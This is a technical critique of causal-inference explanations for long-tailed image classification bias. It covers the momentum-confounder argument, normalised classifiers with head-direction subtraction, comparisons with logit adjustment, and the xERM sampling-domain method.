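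The linear experiment is consistent with this explanation. Random inputs between 0 and 1 have a large common component too, with a cosine of about 0.87 between a typical input and the mean. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance* also reports that when the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so that the model learns each independently, gradient descent fits all classes quickly despite the imbalance.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Tang and colleagues' paper doubted that the assumption held outside extreme cases, such as a head with 99% of the data, and asked at what proportion it started to fail. Tang and colleagues answered that their gains shrank as the imbalance ratio fell from 100 to 10, but did not collapse. They add in the paper that balanced data still has a mean feature, but all classes should have almost the same cosine with it, so none should benefit. They illustrate this with the average face in a balanced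 set of faces, but do not measure the cosines.

The formula for the mean feature gives the reviewer a more direct answer. The lean changes smoothly with the class priors, so there is no breaking point.

Another reviewer asked how they had chosen the decay rate μ. They replied that they had not studied it systematically, since it mainly affects the length of the moving average and their method uses only its direction, d̂. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it weakens the premise that momentum is a common cause. If changing μ hardly changes d̂ for a given set of features, then d̂ depends on the features and the class frequencies, and very little on momentum.

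### Can one adjust for a variable with a single observed value?

Backdoor adjustment averages over the values of a confounder, so the confounder has to vary. Tang and colleagues write that when μ and the learning rate are fixed, M is a function of the network's initial weights and the sampling of batches, and they conclude that it has infinitely many possible values. These values belong to different training runs, and within one finished network M is the same for every image.

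A constant cannot create a correlation. Among the images that one network classifies, M can't make some features and some predictions occur together, because it is the same for all of them. The two formulas for observed and adjusted probability then also coincide, since each sum has only one term:

P(y | x) = P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x, m)

The same conclusion follows from how the network computes its logits. Kaddour and colleagues stress that claims about interventions rest on knowledge of the system, including what the intervention physically means. Intervening on the features here would mean replacing the backbone's output with a chosen vector h. The last layer would compute w_y · h + b_y, as it does when a photograph produces h, so setting the features and observing them give the same logits.

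The reviewer who asked about the 99% head similarly worried that the conditional probability might be the same without the do-operator. Tang and colleagues replied that the adjustment is an intervention carried out through observation and corresponds to a different factorisation of the probabilities. This answer is correct for a confounder that varies in the data, but they observe only one value of M.

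Training many networks would supply more values of the momentum M, but averaging over them would not remove the bias, because every run learns from the same long-tailed data and its momentum is biased in the same direction. If every run gives a tail image an 86% probability of belonging to the head class, the average is also 86%. Removing the bias would require setting M to the value it would have had with balanced data, which is an intervention on M rather than an adjustment for it. Averaging is also technically difficult because separately trained networks do not share feature coordinates, so a vector that represents a pig in one network may represent nothing in particular in another.

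Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot sum over infinitely many values of M. They argue that a finite dataset contains only one sample for each value, so the number of values that matter equals the number of samples. This makes more sense if M stands for the velocity at each training step, which varies within a run. But then all 512 images in a batch share one value. Since the batches are random, the velocity from earlier steps also contains almost no information about which classes come next.

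In practice, Tang and colleagues replace the sum over M with an average over K equal groups of feature channels, with K = 2 on ImageNet-LT, and describe this as finer sampling. Both groups come from the same training run, so they share the same M. One reviewer objected that this device was unrelated to the theory and made the theory harder to judge, but was satisfied after Tang and colleagues pointed to results with K = 1. Those results show that the method does not depend on the grouping, but do not provide a second value of M. The meta-reviewer mentioned weaknesses in some theoretical details, recorded that the reviewers considered their concerns addressed, and called the work a strong contribution.

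The graph also leaves out a route from M to the logits through the classifier weights w_y. The optimiser trains these weights with momentum, as it does the backbone, so M can affect the logits without going through the features or the head direction. An adjustment for the confounder would have to account for this route too.

### The evidence from varying the decay rate

The most direct evidence for a role of momentum is a plot by Tang and colleagues, who vary μ between 0.78 and 0.98. It shows the change in accuracy relative to μ = 0.98 for all classes together and for the many-shot, medium-shot and few-shot classes separately. They conclude that the few-shot classes are the most vulnerable to momentum.

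A relative scale exaggerates changes in the tail. The plain softmax network described earlier had a recall of about 9% on few-shot classes and 66% on many-shot classes. A gain of three percentage points would be a relative gain of about 34% on the few-shot classes and under 5% on the many-shot classes. The few-shot curve could therefore rise much more steeply even if every group gained the same number of points.

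Changing μ also changes the size of the steps. Each gradient eventually moves the weights by lr · g / (1 − μ), which is 4.5 times lr · g at μ = 0.78, 10 times at 0.9 and 50 times at 0.98, an 11-fold difference across the plot. Tang and colleagues do not mention changing the learning rate to compensate. The baseline at μ = 0.98 may simply have taken steps that were too large, which would probably hurt classes with few images most.

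Even if the plot is accurate, most of the bias remains unexplained. If few-shot accuracy started at 9%, a relative gain of 70%, at the top of the plot's scale, would raise it to about 15%, still far below many-shot accuracy. The plotted momentum values also stop well above zero. At the lowest, μ = 0.78, the velocity still has an effective length of four or five batches.

A cleaner test would include μ = 0, adjust the learning rate to keep lr / (1 − μ) constant, and report accuracy in percentage points. It would also repeat the comparison on a balanced dataset of the same size, to check whether momentum harms rare classes specifically or small datasets in general. If momentum were the main cause, most of the accuracy gap between head and tail classes would disappear at μ = 0.

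Tang and colleagues give two further plots, both at μ = 0.9. The average length of the feature vectors changes from head to tail classes, and the classifier weight vectors tend to be longer for classes with more images. Neither plot compares two decay rates, so they show that the trained network differs between head and tail classes but not that momentum caused the difference.

### Weight lengths under SGD and Adam

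Menon and colleagues did compare two optimisers, but to test a different claim, that common classes have longer weight vectors. The length-based version of weight normalisation relies on this. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, using either momentum SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the update rule given above) or Adam, and repeated each experiment five times.

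With SGD, the lengths of the weight vectors closely followed class frequency. With Adam, they were either unrelated to frequency or greater for rarer classes. The two optimisers still reached comparable balanced errors. Menon and colleagues attribute the difference in lengths to the optimisers' implicit bias, which is each one's tendency to reach certain solutions among the many that fit the training data.

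This shows that long-tailed bias does not require long weight vectors for head classes. It also shows that a moving average of gradients is not enough to produce them, since Adam uses one too. The score w_y · h depends on the length of w_y, the length of h and the angle between them, so a network can favour head classes without giving them longer weight vectors. The plot of weight lengths at μ = 0.9 is therefore poor evidence for a general effect of momentum.

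The experiment does not refute the claim that momentum causes the bias. Tang and colleagues explicitly count Adam's moving average, controlled by its "betas", as momentum, so by their definition both networks used momentum. Menon and colleagues did not train a network without momentum, and they did not measure the head direction or the lengths of the features in this comparison. The networks could also have comparable balanced errors but different errors on each class, because a better result on the tail could offset a worse one on the head.

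More recent work suggests that how an optimiser uses its momentum affects accuracy on minority classes, at least early in training. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) compares Muon, which equalises the strengths of the different directions in each momentum update, with Signum, which uses only the signs of the momentum, and a third optimiser, NMD. On CIFAR-10 with 20 times as many images in each majority class as in each minority class, a ResNet-18 trained with Muon reached about 20% accuracy on the minority classes after one epoch, compared with less than 10% for the other two optimisers. All three performed similarly on balanced data.

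Muon and Signum both use momentum, so its presence cannot explain the difference between them. The optimiser can evidently affect how quickly a network learns rare classes, but this claim is weaker than Tang and colleagues' and is consistent with the statistical account. The difference between the two optimisers was largest early in training, and on CIFAR-100 the degree of imbalance had less effect on how they compared.

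### A later test in federated learning

The most striking later evidence against momentum comes from federated learning, in which many devices, called clients, train a shared model without sharing their data. In each round, some of the clients train on their own images and a server averages their updates. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FedWCM*, studied a version called FedCM, in which each client's step combines its own gradient with the average direction Δ of the previous round:

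v = α g + (1 − α) Δ

A small α means a lot of momentum. They compared FedCM with FedAvg, the standard method without this term, and with their own FedWCM, which adjusts α from round to round and gives more weight to clients that have rare classes. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent and averaged over three runs, was:

| Imbalance ratio | FedAvg | FedCM | FedWCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | 79.06 | 81.26 | 82.42 |
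| 2 | 75.35 | 67.93 | 79.26 |
| 10 | 62.32 | 21.75 | 69.05 |
| 100 | 45.67 | 18.65 | 49.83 |

Momentum helps slightly on balanced data but does severe harm at an imbalance ratio of 10. The 40-point gap is far too large to be noise, and Tang and colleagues' account requires this kind of interaction between momentum and imbalance.

FedCM's failure on long-tailed data may not be the same phenomenon as the bias of an ordinary long-tailed classifier. FedCM mostly failed to converge, whereas an ordinary classifier converges and does well on the head classes. Even with a balanced loss or a balanced sampler, FedCM's accuracy stayed below 30% at an imbalance ratio of 10, so the problem was more than a class bias that such corrections could remove. FedCM's momentum also differs from that of ordinary SGD because its Δ comes from the small group of clients that took part in the previous round, and stays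 fixed while the current clients take many local steps.

The damage also does not grow steadily with the imbalance. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, FedCM's accuracy was 39% at an imbalance ratio of 20 but 74% at a ratio of 100. On CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 10, FedCM was slightly more accurate than FedAvg (29.5% against 28.4%).

Li and colleagues explain the failures by a collapse in which the majority classes take over the neurons that represent the minority classes. They found that sudden changes in the concentration of the neurons' activity coincided with sharp drops in accuracy. They say that non-convergence was difficult to prove, and cite Tang and colleagues' causal analysis as qualitative support, so their explanation does not independently confirm the graph.

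FedAvg, which has no momentum term like FedCM's, also loses accuracy, falling from 79% on the balanced data to 46% at an imbalance ratio of 100, partly because it has fewer training images. In this setting, momentum can make training fail on a long-tailed problem that already causes a large loss of accuracy without it.

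## Normalised classifiers and subtraction of the head direction

Tang and colleagues turn their causal graph into a classifier in two steps. The first, de-confounded training, divides each class score by the lengths of the vectors that produced it while the network is being trained. The second, total direct effect inference, subtracts the part of each score that comes from the head direction when the network makes predictions. On ImageNet-LT, the first step raised overall accuracy from 45.0% to 48.6%, and the second raised it to 51.8%. The derivation relies on several design choices that do not follow from the graph, and the second step is closely related to logit adjustment.

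### From backdoor adjustment to a normalised logit

The derivation starts from backdoor adjustment over the momentum M:

P(y | do(h)) = Σ_m P(y | h, m) P(m)

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

Σ_m P(y, h | m) P(m) / P(h | m)

Statisticians call the second form inverse probability weighting. Feature vectors that are common under a given m get a small weight and unusual ones get a large weight, which cancels the association between M and the features. The divisor P(h | m) is the propensity score. If the graph is right, both formulas are exact. The remaining steps are approximations or modelling choices:

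1. Replace the sum over m with samples from a single trained network.
2. Split the feature vector and each weight vector into K equal groups of channels, and treat the groups as K samples.
3. Use the ordinary score w_y · h as the numerator and ‖h‖ · ‖w_y‖ + γ‖h‖ in place of the propensity score, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and γ is a small constant.
4. Multiply the ratio by a scale s and pass the result through the softmax.

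This gives the normalised logit

z_y(h) = (s/K) Σ_k (w_yk · h_k) / ((‖w_yk‖ + γ) ‖h_k‖)

where h_k and w_yk are the k-th groups of channels. On ImageNet-LT, Tang and colleagues used K = 2, s = 16 and γ = 1/32.

With only one value of m, de-confounded training estimates an ordinary conditional probability. The later causal paper *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) describes it as computing P(Y | x, m).

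The stand-in for the propensity score is also hard to justify. The true score P(h | m) does not depend on the class, so in a single run, dividing by it would rescale the probabilities of all classes equally and leave the prediction unchanged. The divisor used instead contains ‖w_y‖, which differs between classes, so it can change the prediction. It also divides the logit inside the softmax, whereas inverse probability weighting divides a probability. Tang and colleagues told the reviewers that this term could take many forms and that they had adapted theirs from an earlier classifier.

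None of this means that normalisation is a bad idea. With K = 1, the logit is

s · cos(h, w_y) · ‖w_y‖ / (‖w_y‖ + γ)

where cos(h, w_y) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A class with a long weight vector therefore has almost no advantage over one with a short vector. This is useful under SGD with momentum, where, as Menon and colleagues found, common classes tend to have longer weight vectors.

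The scale s matters more than the causal derivation suggests. Suppose an image has a cosine of 1 with its true class and 0 with the other 999. The softmax then gives the true class a probability of about 75% if s = 8 and over 99.9% if s = 16. A scale of 8 therefore limits the network's confidence even for a perfect match. On the ImageNet-LT validation set, before any subtraction, few-shot accuracy was 1.6% at s = 8, 15.2% at s = 16 and 13.0% at s = 32.

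### Comparison with the cosine classifier

The reviewer who objected to the K groups also said that the trained classifier closely resembled earlier normalised classifiers, that γ was the only difference, and that tuning it might explain the gain. Setting γ = 0 and K = 1 does give the cosine classifier, which researchers had already used for learning from few examples. The earlier capsule classifier divides by (‖h‖ + 1) · ‖w_y‖ instead.

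Tang and colleagues replied with results for K = 1. The full comparison on the ImageNet-LT test set, in per cent of all images, is:

| Classifier | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 1, with subtraction | K = 2, with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 47.6 | 48.1 | 50.5 | 51.1 |
| Capsule | 46.5 | 47.6 | 50.6 | 51.2 |
| De-confounded | 47.9 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 51.8 |

The reply answers the objection about K, since the method reaches 51.4% without the groups, compared with 49.9% for the best two-stage method in the table. But the table also supports the reviewer's other point. At equal K and without subtraction, the de-confounded classifier beats the cosine classifier by only 0.3 or 0.5 points. Tang and colleagues give one figure per setting, so differences this small could be noise.

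γ does not need careful tuning, since validation accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 49.8% as γ changed from 1/64 to 1/16. A lucky choice of γ is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but γ also appears to have little effect.

De-confounded training should produce better features if it protects the backbone from a harmful effect of momentum. In *Cross-Domain Empirical Risk Minimization for Unbiased Long-tailed Classification*, Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2021) compared the features by freezing backbones trained on long-tailed data and retraining the classifiers on the full, balanced datasets. Plain and de-confounded backbones both reached 56.5% on ImageNet, 52.6% on CIFAR-100 and 43.8% on Places. The gain from normalisation therefore seems to come from the classifier, not from better features.

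### Controlled, natural and total direct effects

A direct effect is the part of a cause's effect that does not pass through a given mediator. Its size can depend on the value at which one holds the mediator, so there are several definitions. Here the cause is the feature vector h, the mediator D is its component along the head direction, and the outcome is a class's logit. Let Y(h, d) be the logit for features h when D has the value d, let h₀ be a null input, and let d(h) be the value of D that h would normally produce. The definitions are:

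- controlled direct effect: Y(h, d₀) − Y(h₀, d₀), with d₀ fixed by the experimenter
- natural direct effect: Y(h, d(h₀)) − Y(h₀, d(h₀))
- total direct effect: Y(h, d(h)) − Y(h₀, d(h))

Suppose a drug cures 30% of patients who do not know they are taking it and 50% of those who do. A sugar pill cures 10% of patients who believe it is the drug, and nobody recovers without treatment. The natural direct effect of the drug is 30 − 0 = 30 points, and the total direct effect is 50 − 10 = 40 points. The controlled direct effect is 30 or 40 points, depending on whether the experimenter fixes belief at "no" or "yes". If the drug cured 40% of the patients who knew about it, the effects of drug and belief would add up, and all three definitions would give 30 points.

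Tang and colleagues use these definitions to classify earlier methods. In their reading, one-stage rebalancing, including the adaptive margin loss of Cao and colleagues, computes a controlled direct effect because it holds D constant throughout training. Two-stage training computes a natural direct effect because freezing the backbone cuts the arrow from momentum to features, and the balanced second stage gives a head direction that favours no class.

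They argue that the total direct effect is better than the natural direct effect because it keeps the image's own value of D in both terms, which preserves useful information such as a warthog's resemblance to a pig.

This argument holds only if the two paths interact, as they do in the first version of the drug example. They do not interact in a linear classifier, because the logit is the sum of w_y · d and w_y · (h − d). If the null input sets the remainder h − d to zero, subtracting its logit leaves w_y · (h − d) whatever value D has. The three direct effects are therefore equal, and dividing every term by the same number keeps them equal. So the choice between them cannot explain why the subtraction outperforms two-stage training.

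Tang and colleagues similarly write in their appendix that the natural and total effects "should be theoretically identical" in long-tailed classification. They expect a difference when non-linear modules process the features, because retraining a linear classifier can then remove only a linear approximation of the bias. As evidence, they cite a two-stage model with a non-linear memory module, which reached 48.7% on ImageNet-LT, against 49.4% and 49.9% for two simpler two-stage methods. The gaps are small, and the models differ in other ways.

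### The subtraction step by step

To compute the second term of the total direct effect, Tang and colleagues replace h in the numerator of the normalised logit with its head component, d = ‖h‖ cos(h, d̂) d̂, where d̂ is the unit head direction. They leave the divisor unchanged, so ‖h‖ cancels. With K = 1, the corrected score is

z_y(h) − α · s · cos(h, d̂) · (w_y · d̂) / (‖w_y‖ + γ)

With more groups, the classifier computes the subtraction separately in each group and averages the results. Tang and colleagues add α to adjust the strength of the subtraction, and α = 1 corresponds to the definition of the total direct effect.

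Take two feature dimensions, with K = 1, γ = 0 and s = 1. The head direction is (1, 0), the head class has the weight vector (1, 0), and the tail class has (0.6, 0.8). An image has the features (0.95, 0.312), a vector of length one. Its scores are

head: 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.312 = 0.95

tail: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.312 = 0.82

The head class wins. The image's cosine with the head direction is 0.95, so at α = 1 the subtraction gives

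head: 0.95 − 0.95 × 1 = 0

tail: 0.82 − 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.25

The tail class now has the higher score. The example shows how the correction works but not that the new label is right. After the subtraction, the label depends only on the second coordinate, so even an image at (0.999, 0.045), almost a perfect match for the head class, would be assigned to the tail class. The effect is less extreme in a real network with a thousand classes because the mean feature does not coincide with any one class's weight vector.

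### Why the best strength can be three

Tang and colleagues chose α = 3.0 for ImageNet-LT, 1.5 for CIFAR-100-LT and 1.0 for CIFAR-10-LT. A value of 3 does more than remove an indirect effect. The original score contains the head component once, so subtracting it three times multiplies it by −2. Any feature along the head direction that counted in favour of a class now counts against it twice as strongly.

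A tip in the instructions for their code, *Long-Tailed image Classification*, makes this value easier to understand. For datasets without a separate validation set, it recommends an α that makes α · cos(h, d̂) about 1 on average. If the ImageNet-LT value follows this pattern, the average cosine there is about one third. The subtraction for an average image is then

s · (w_y · d̂) / (‖w_y‖ + γ)

This is a fixed offset for each class.

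A slightly different treatment of the null input gives the same offset. Tang and colleagues divide the head component d by the length of the original feature vector h. If they divided it by its own length instead, the cosine would cancel, and α = 1 would give the fixed offset for every image. The dependence on the image and the need for a large α therefore come from the choice of divisor, which the causal graph does not determine.

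### Results on the benchmarks

The ImageNet-LT test results below, in per cent, are for a ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, trained for 90 epochs:

| Method | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear classifier | 66.1 | 38.4 | 8.9 | 45.0 |
| Best two-stage method | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |
| Normalised classifier | 67.9 | 42.7 | 14.7 | 48.6 |
| Normalised, with subtraction | 62.7 | 48.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 |

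Normalisation improves accuracy on all three groups of classes. Subtracting the head direction more than doubles few-shot accuracy but lowers many-shot accuracy by about five points, a trade-off also seen with logit adjustment.

Tang and colleagues tuned α on a balanced validation set with 20 images per class. Overall accuracy there was 53.3% at both α = 2.5 and α = 3.0, but the higher value raised few-shot accuracy from 29.4% to 32.6% and lowered many-shot accuracy from 66.2% to 64.5%. At α = 3.5, few-shot accuracy rose to 36.0% and overall accuracy fell to 52.9%.

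The method does not need to know the class distribution during training, as advertised on its code page, *Long-Tailed-Recognition.pytorch*. This could be an advantage when images arrive in a stream. But choosing α on a balanced validation set already assumes that every class counts equally. If the validation data were skewed towards the head, the best α would probably be lower.

On CIFAR-10-LT, the subtraction raised accuracy from 71.7% to 80.6% at an imbalance ratio of 100, but only from 86.8% to 88.5% at a ratio of 10. On CIFAR-100-LT, it raised accuracy from 40.5% to 44.1% at a ratio of 100 and from 58.9% to 59.6% at a ratio of 10. Tang and colleagues added the CIFAR experiments during peer review and later revised the results after finding that their set-up differed from that of the methods they compared against, partly because they had started from pre-trained weights. The correction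 lowered their result for CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100 from 47.3% to the 44.1% given here.

Other groups have compared the full method with post-hoc logit adjustment. One comparison has the same first author as the original method. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, reran both in one codebase on two new long-tailed datasets, ImageNet-GLT and MSCOCO-GLT. Overall accuracy in per cent was:

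| Source and dataset | Plain softmax | Normalised, with subtraction | Post-hoc logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, ImageNet-LT, 180 epochs | 48.2 | 52.0 | 52.8 |
| Hong and colleagues, Places-LT | 31.5 | 32.4 | 38.7 |
| Hong and colleagues, iNaturalist 2018 | 65.0 | 63.9 | 69.3 |
| Zhu, Niu and colleagues, ImageNet-LT, 90 epochs | 49.0 | 51.8 | 48.9 |
| Zhu, Niu and colleagues, Places-LT | 30.5 | 38.1 | 38.3 |
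| Zhu, Niu and colleagues, iNaturalist 2018 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 66.2 |
| Tang, Tao and colleagues, ImageNet-GLT | 42.5 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
| Tang, Tao and colleagues, MSCOCO-GLT | 72.3 | 73.8 | 75.5 |

Logit adjustment is ahead in seven of the eight rows, often by a small margin. The exception is ImageNet-LT after 90 epochs, where plain softmax networks are still undertrained.

The two Places-LT results for the subtraction differ by almost six points, although both groups used a ResNet-152. In Hong and colleagues' version, few-shot accuracy was 40.4% and many-shot accuracy only 23.8%, which looks like an overcorrection. A poorly chosen α would explain this. The suitable α varies between datasets, whereas logit adjustment has a default strength of 1.

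### The same kind of offset, scaled by the image

With K = 1, let u_y = s (w_y · d̂) / (‖w_y‖ + γ). Applied to the same logits, the two corrections are

total direct effect: z_y(h) − α · cos(h, d̂) · u_y

logit adjustment: z_y(h) − τ · log π_y

Logit adjustment and removal of the head direction both subtract an amount that depends on the class. Logit adjustment calculates this amount from the class counts, so it is the same for every image. When the head direction is removed, the amount comes from the trained weights and grows with the image's resemblance to the mean feature.

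The two methods rank the classes identically for an image if the offsets α cos(h, d̂) u_y and τ log π_y differ by the same amount for every class. This holds for all images only if u_y is a linear function of log π_y and every image has the same cosine with the head direction. The methods can still agree on the top class when the differences are only roughly equal.

In the two-class example with s = 16 and α = 1, subtracting the head direction lowers the head score by 16 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.6) = 6.1 more than the tail score for the image with a cosine of 0.95. For an image with a cosine of 0.3, the difference is only 1.9. Logit adjustment applies the same correction to both images, and that correction would equal 6.1 at an imbalance ratio of about 440 and 1.9 at a ratio of about 7.

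There is a statistical reason to expect u_y to follow class frequency. To fit the training posterior, a network has to include log π_y in its scores. Tang and colleagues' classifiers have no offset b_y for each class, so they can include log π_y only through the features. A component that all images share, most obviously the mean feature, works almost like a constant input. The network can then give common classes a larger w_y · d̂, and subtracting this term removes much of the class prior.

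This explanation is incomplete. If the head component contained exactly the log prior, α = 1 would be the right strength, but the best value on ImageNet-LT was about 3. Some of the class bias may lie in other directions, or the rare classes may need overcorrection because they have so few images. A plot of w_y · d̂ against log π_y would help to decide between these possibilities. Tang and colleagues plot the lengths of the weight vectors, but not this product.

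*Structured Sparse R-CNN for Direct Scene Graph Generation* (2021) compares the two corrections in models that label the relations between objects in a picture. It describes total direct effect inference as formally similar to logit adjustment, but more computationally demanding, because it calculates statistics for each instance, and without the adjustable strength τ. In the image classifier, α plays the role of τ. Tang, Tao and colleagues also list both methods under "post-hoc distribution adjustment".

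### The one-dimensional example

In their appendix, Tang and colleagues compare their method with rebalancing, using an example with two classes and one feature. The feature values in each class follow a bell curve, and the classifier's boundary is at zero. Training on imbalanced data leaves a boundary that does not suit a balanced test set. One-stage rebalancing corrects the class proportions but learns a bad backbone. Two-stage rebalancing keeps the backbone and classifies correctly by moving the boundary. Their method also classifies correctly, but it moves the features instead of the boundary.

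They agree because moving every feature to the right has the same effect as moving the boundary to the left. For instance, suppose the classes are Gaussian with centres at −1 and 1 and a variance of one, and 95% of the training images come from the class at −1. The best boundary is at (ln 19)/2 ≈ 1.47 for the training population and at 0 for balanced data. Moving the boundary left by 1.47, adding 1.47 to every feature, or subtracting the log priors from the scores all make the same correction.

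Tang and colleagues' example illustrates subtracting a constant, but their formula subtracts an offset that scales with the image. In one dimension, the head direction can only be 1 or −1, so an image's component along it is the entire feature. Subtracting that component at α = 1 would leave zero for every image.

### Changing the class counts, the test set or the optimiser

With equal class counts, logit adjustment has no effect, and the subtraction should have little. Tang, Tao and colleagues trained on balanced classes and tested on images chosen to even out attributes such as colour and background. On MSCOCO-GLT, logit adjustment left accuracy unchanged at 50.2%, while the normalised classifier with subtraction reached 50.8%. On ImageNet-GLT, with 114 training images per class, the normalised classifier with subtraction scored 41.4%, against 41.7% for the plain classifier. These differences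 are small, as expected under both accounts, though they also include any effect of normalisation.

For unequal counts, logit adjustment makes a more specific prediction than subtraction of the head direction. Doubling the number of images in one class raises that class's offset by nearly ln 2 ≈ 0.69 relative to the others. The subtraction has no comparable rule because its offset depends on the weights and features that the network learns from the new data.

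The methods differ more clearly when the test frequencies change. Logit adjustment can add the log of the new test prior, but total direct effect inference has no term for it. When Zhu, Niu and colleagues skewed the ImageNet-LT test set towards the head at a ratio of 50, the subtraction reached 63.0% accuracy and plain cross-entropy 67.7%. Hong and colleagues found that adding the log test prior to the subtraction's scores raised accuracy from 64.1% to 66.7% on such a test set, and from 38.4% to 46.7% when the skew was reversed. The subtraction's scores therefore behave much like those of a classifier corrected for a uniform test set, as expected under the class-frequency account.

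Tang and colleagues met a version of this problem themselves on LVIS, a dataset for finding and outlining objects. The detector has a "background" class for regions without an object, and most training regions belong to it. The subtraction treated this class as an ordinary head class and lowered average precision, a summary of detection quality, from 25.7 to 23.4. They then kept the background probability p₀ from before the subtraction and rescaled the probabilities q_y from after it for all other classes:

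(1 − p₀) · q_y / (1 − q₀)

Average precision rose to 28.4. The paper describes the background as a "good" bias that the method should keep. The class-frequency account gives a simpler reason to keep it: most regions are also background at test time, so there is no mismatch to correct.

The two accounts differ most on the role of the optimiser. If momentum causes the bias, reducing the decay rate μ should reduce the benefit of the subtraction, and with μ = 0 there should be little left to subtract. On the class-frequency account, a network trained without momentum still learns the training prior and needs the same offset.

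None of the benchmark comparisons tests this, because Tang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both trained with μ = 0.9, and Zhu, Niu and colleagues followed their settings. Switching from SGD to Adam would not be a clean test. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* reports that gradient descent makes less progress than Adam on rare classes, and the best α or τ could change for that reason alone. A cleaner experiment would vary μ under SGD and measure how much each correction improves the same trained network.

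## Dataset sampling and image attributes as confounders

Later causal papers also assume a hidden common cause, but they place it in the data instead of the optimiser. One identifies it as the sampling of the dataset, and others as image attributes such as pose or background. The sampling variable adds little beyond a change in class frequencies, but attributes can bias a classifier even when every class has the same number of images.

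### A variable for the sampling domain

Zhu, Niu and colleagues complain that most long-tailed methods replace a bias towards the head with a bias towards the tail. They want one classifier that does well on both balanced and long-tailed test sets. Their causal graph has three variables: the image X, the prediction Y and a selection variable S, which is 1 for a long-tailed domain and 0 for a balanced one. It has three arrows:

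- X → Y, because the model predicts the label from the image.
- S → X, because a long-tailed domain supplies more images of head classes.
- S → Y, because a model's predictions follow the class frequencies of the domain it learned from.

This makes S a confounder, with the backdoor path X ← S → Y. Backdoor adjustment averages over its two values:

P(y | do(x)) = ½ P(y | x, S = 1) + ½ P(y | x, S = 0)

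Giving each domain a weight of one half is an assumption, since the data do not determine how common each domain is. S could also have a separate value for every possible set of class frequencies. Zhu, Niu and colleagues use only two values because they consider these the most representative and because a finer division would need too much computation.

In the earlier two-class example, the probability of the head class for a certain image was 86% in the training population and 25% in a balanced one. The adjusted probability is the average of the two, 56%. A classifier that used it would pick the head class, which is the wrong choice for a balanced test set. So even a perfect adjustment is a compromise between the two populations, and Bayes' rule with the right class prior does at least as well on either one.

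### From the adjustment to two losses

Zhu, Niu and colleagues turn the adjustment into a training method called cross-domain empirical risk minimisation, or xERM. They take the expected loss of a classifier f when labels come from P(y | do(x)), and rewrite it as

R(f) = Σ_s Σ_{x,y} L(y, f(x)) · [P(x) / P(x | s)] · P(x, y, s)

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals P(s) / P(s | x). The loss therefore has one part for each domain, and an image gets a large weight in a domain where it is unlikely to occur.

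Every training image comes from the long-tailed domain, so S has only one observed value, as momentum did. The method has to approximate the balanced domain:

1. Train an ordinary network on the long-tailed data.
2. Apply a post-hoc correction to its scores, either logit adjustment or subtraction of the head direction. The corrected network stands in for the balanced domain.
3. For each training image, compute the cross-entropy of the true label under the original network, E₁, and under the corrected one, E₀. Set w = E₁^γ / (E₁^γ + E₀^γ), where γ is a tuned constant between 1.5 and 5.
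4. Train a new network on w times the cross-entropy with the true label, plus 1 − w times the cross-entropy with the corrected network's predicted probabilities.

The third step is based on the idea that an image the original network fits badly probably does not belong to the long-tailed domain. With γ = 2, w is 0.86 for a tail image whose true class gets a probability of 5% from the original network and 30% from the corrected one. For a head image with probabilities of 90% and 70%, w is 0.08. The new network therefore learns the tail image mostly from its label and the head image mostly from the corrected network's softer predictions.

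### Results on balanced and skewed test sets

Accuracy on ImageNet-LT, in per cent, was as follows. The skewed test sets favour the same classes as the training set.

| Method | Balanced test | Skewed, ratio 5 | Skewed, ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 49.0 | 58.0 | 67.7 |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment | 48.9 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| Head-direction subtraction | 51.8 | 57.6 | 63.0 |
| xERM, from logit adjustment | 53.2 | 60.1 | 66.8 |
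| xERM, from subtraction | 54.1 | 60.9 | 67.7 |

The single network in the last row has no information about the test frequencies, yet it beats the plain softmax by five points on balanced data and ties with it on the most skewed data. On the balanced test, it matches the plain softmax's many-shot recall (68.6%) and raises few-shot recall from 15.0% to 27.5%. The subtraction alone raises few-shot recall further, to 31.4%, but loses about six points on the many-shot classes.

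Zhu, Niu and colleagues did not test on data with the reverse skew. They also left out the obvious statistical baseline, a network whose offsets match each test set, because their setting assumes that the test frequencies are unknown.

### What the sampling variable adds to a change of class prior

When the method uses logit adjustment to supply the balanced domain (S = 0), it represents that domain only by the original network's scores minus the log priors. The graph includes S, but the method estimates nothing about it beyond the effect of the class counts.

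The image-specific weights in xERM do more than change the prior, but they do not follow from the causal graph. Each training image appears exactly once in each part of the loss, so inverse probability weights have no uneven sampling to correct. If the domains are equally common, backdoor adjustment therefore gives every image the same weight, w = ½. This is ordinary knowledge distillation, in which a new network learns from a fixed mixture of true labels and another network's predictions.

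Zhu, Niu and colleagues compared their weights with constant ones on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50. Constant weights performed better than the plain softmax but much worse than xERM. They reasonably conclude that xERM is more than distillation. The result also means that the useful part of the method is its departure from the adjustment formula.

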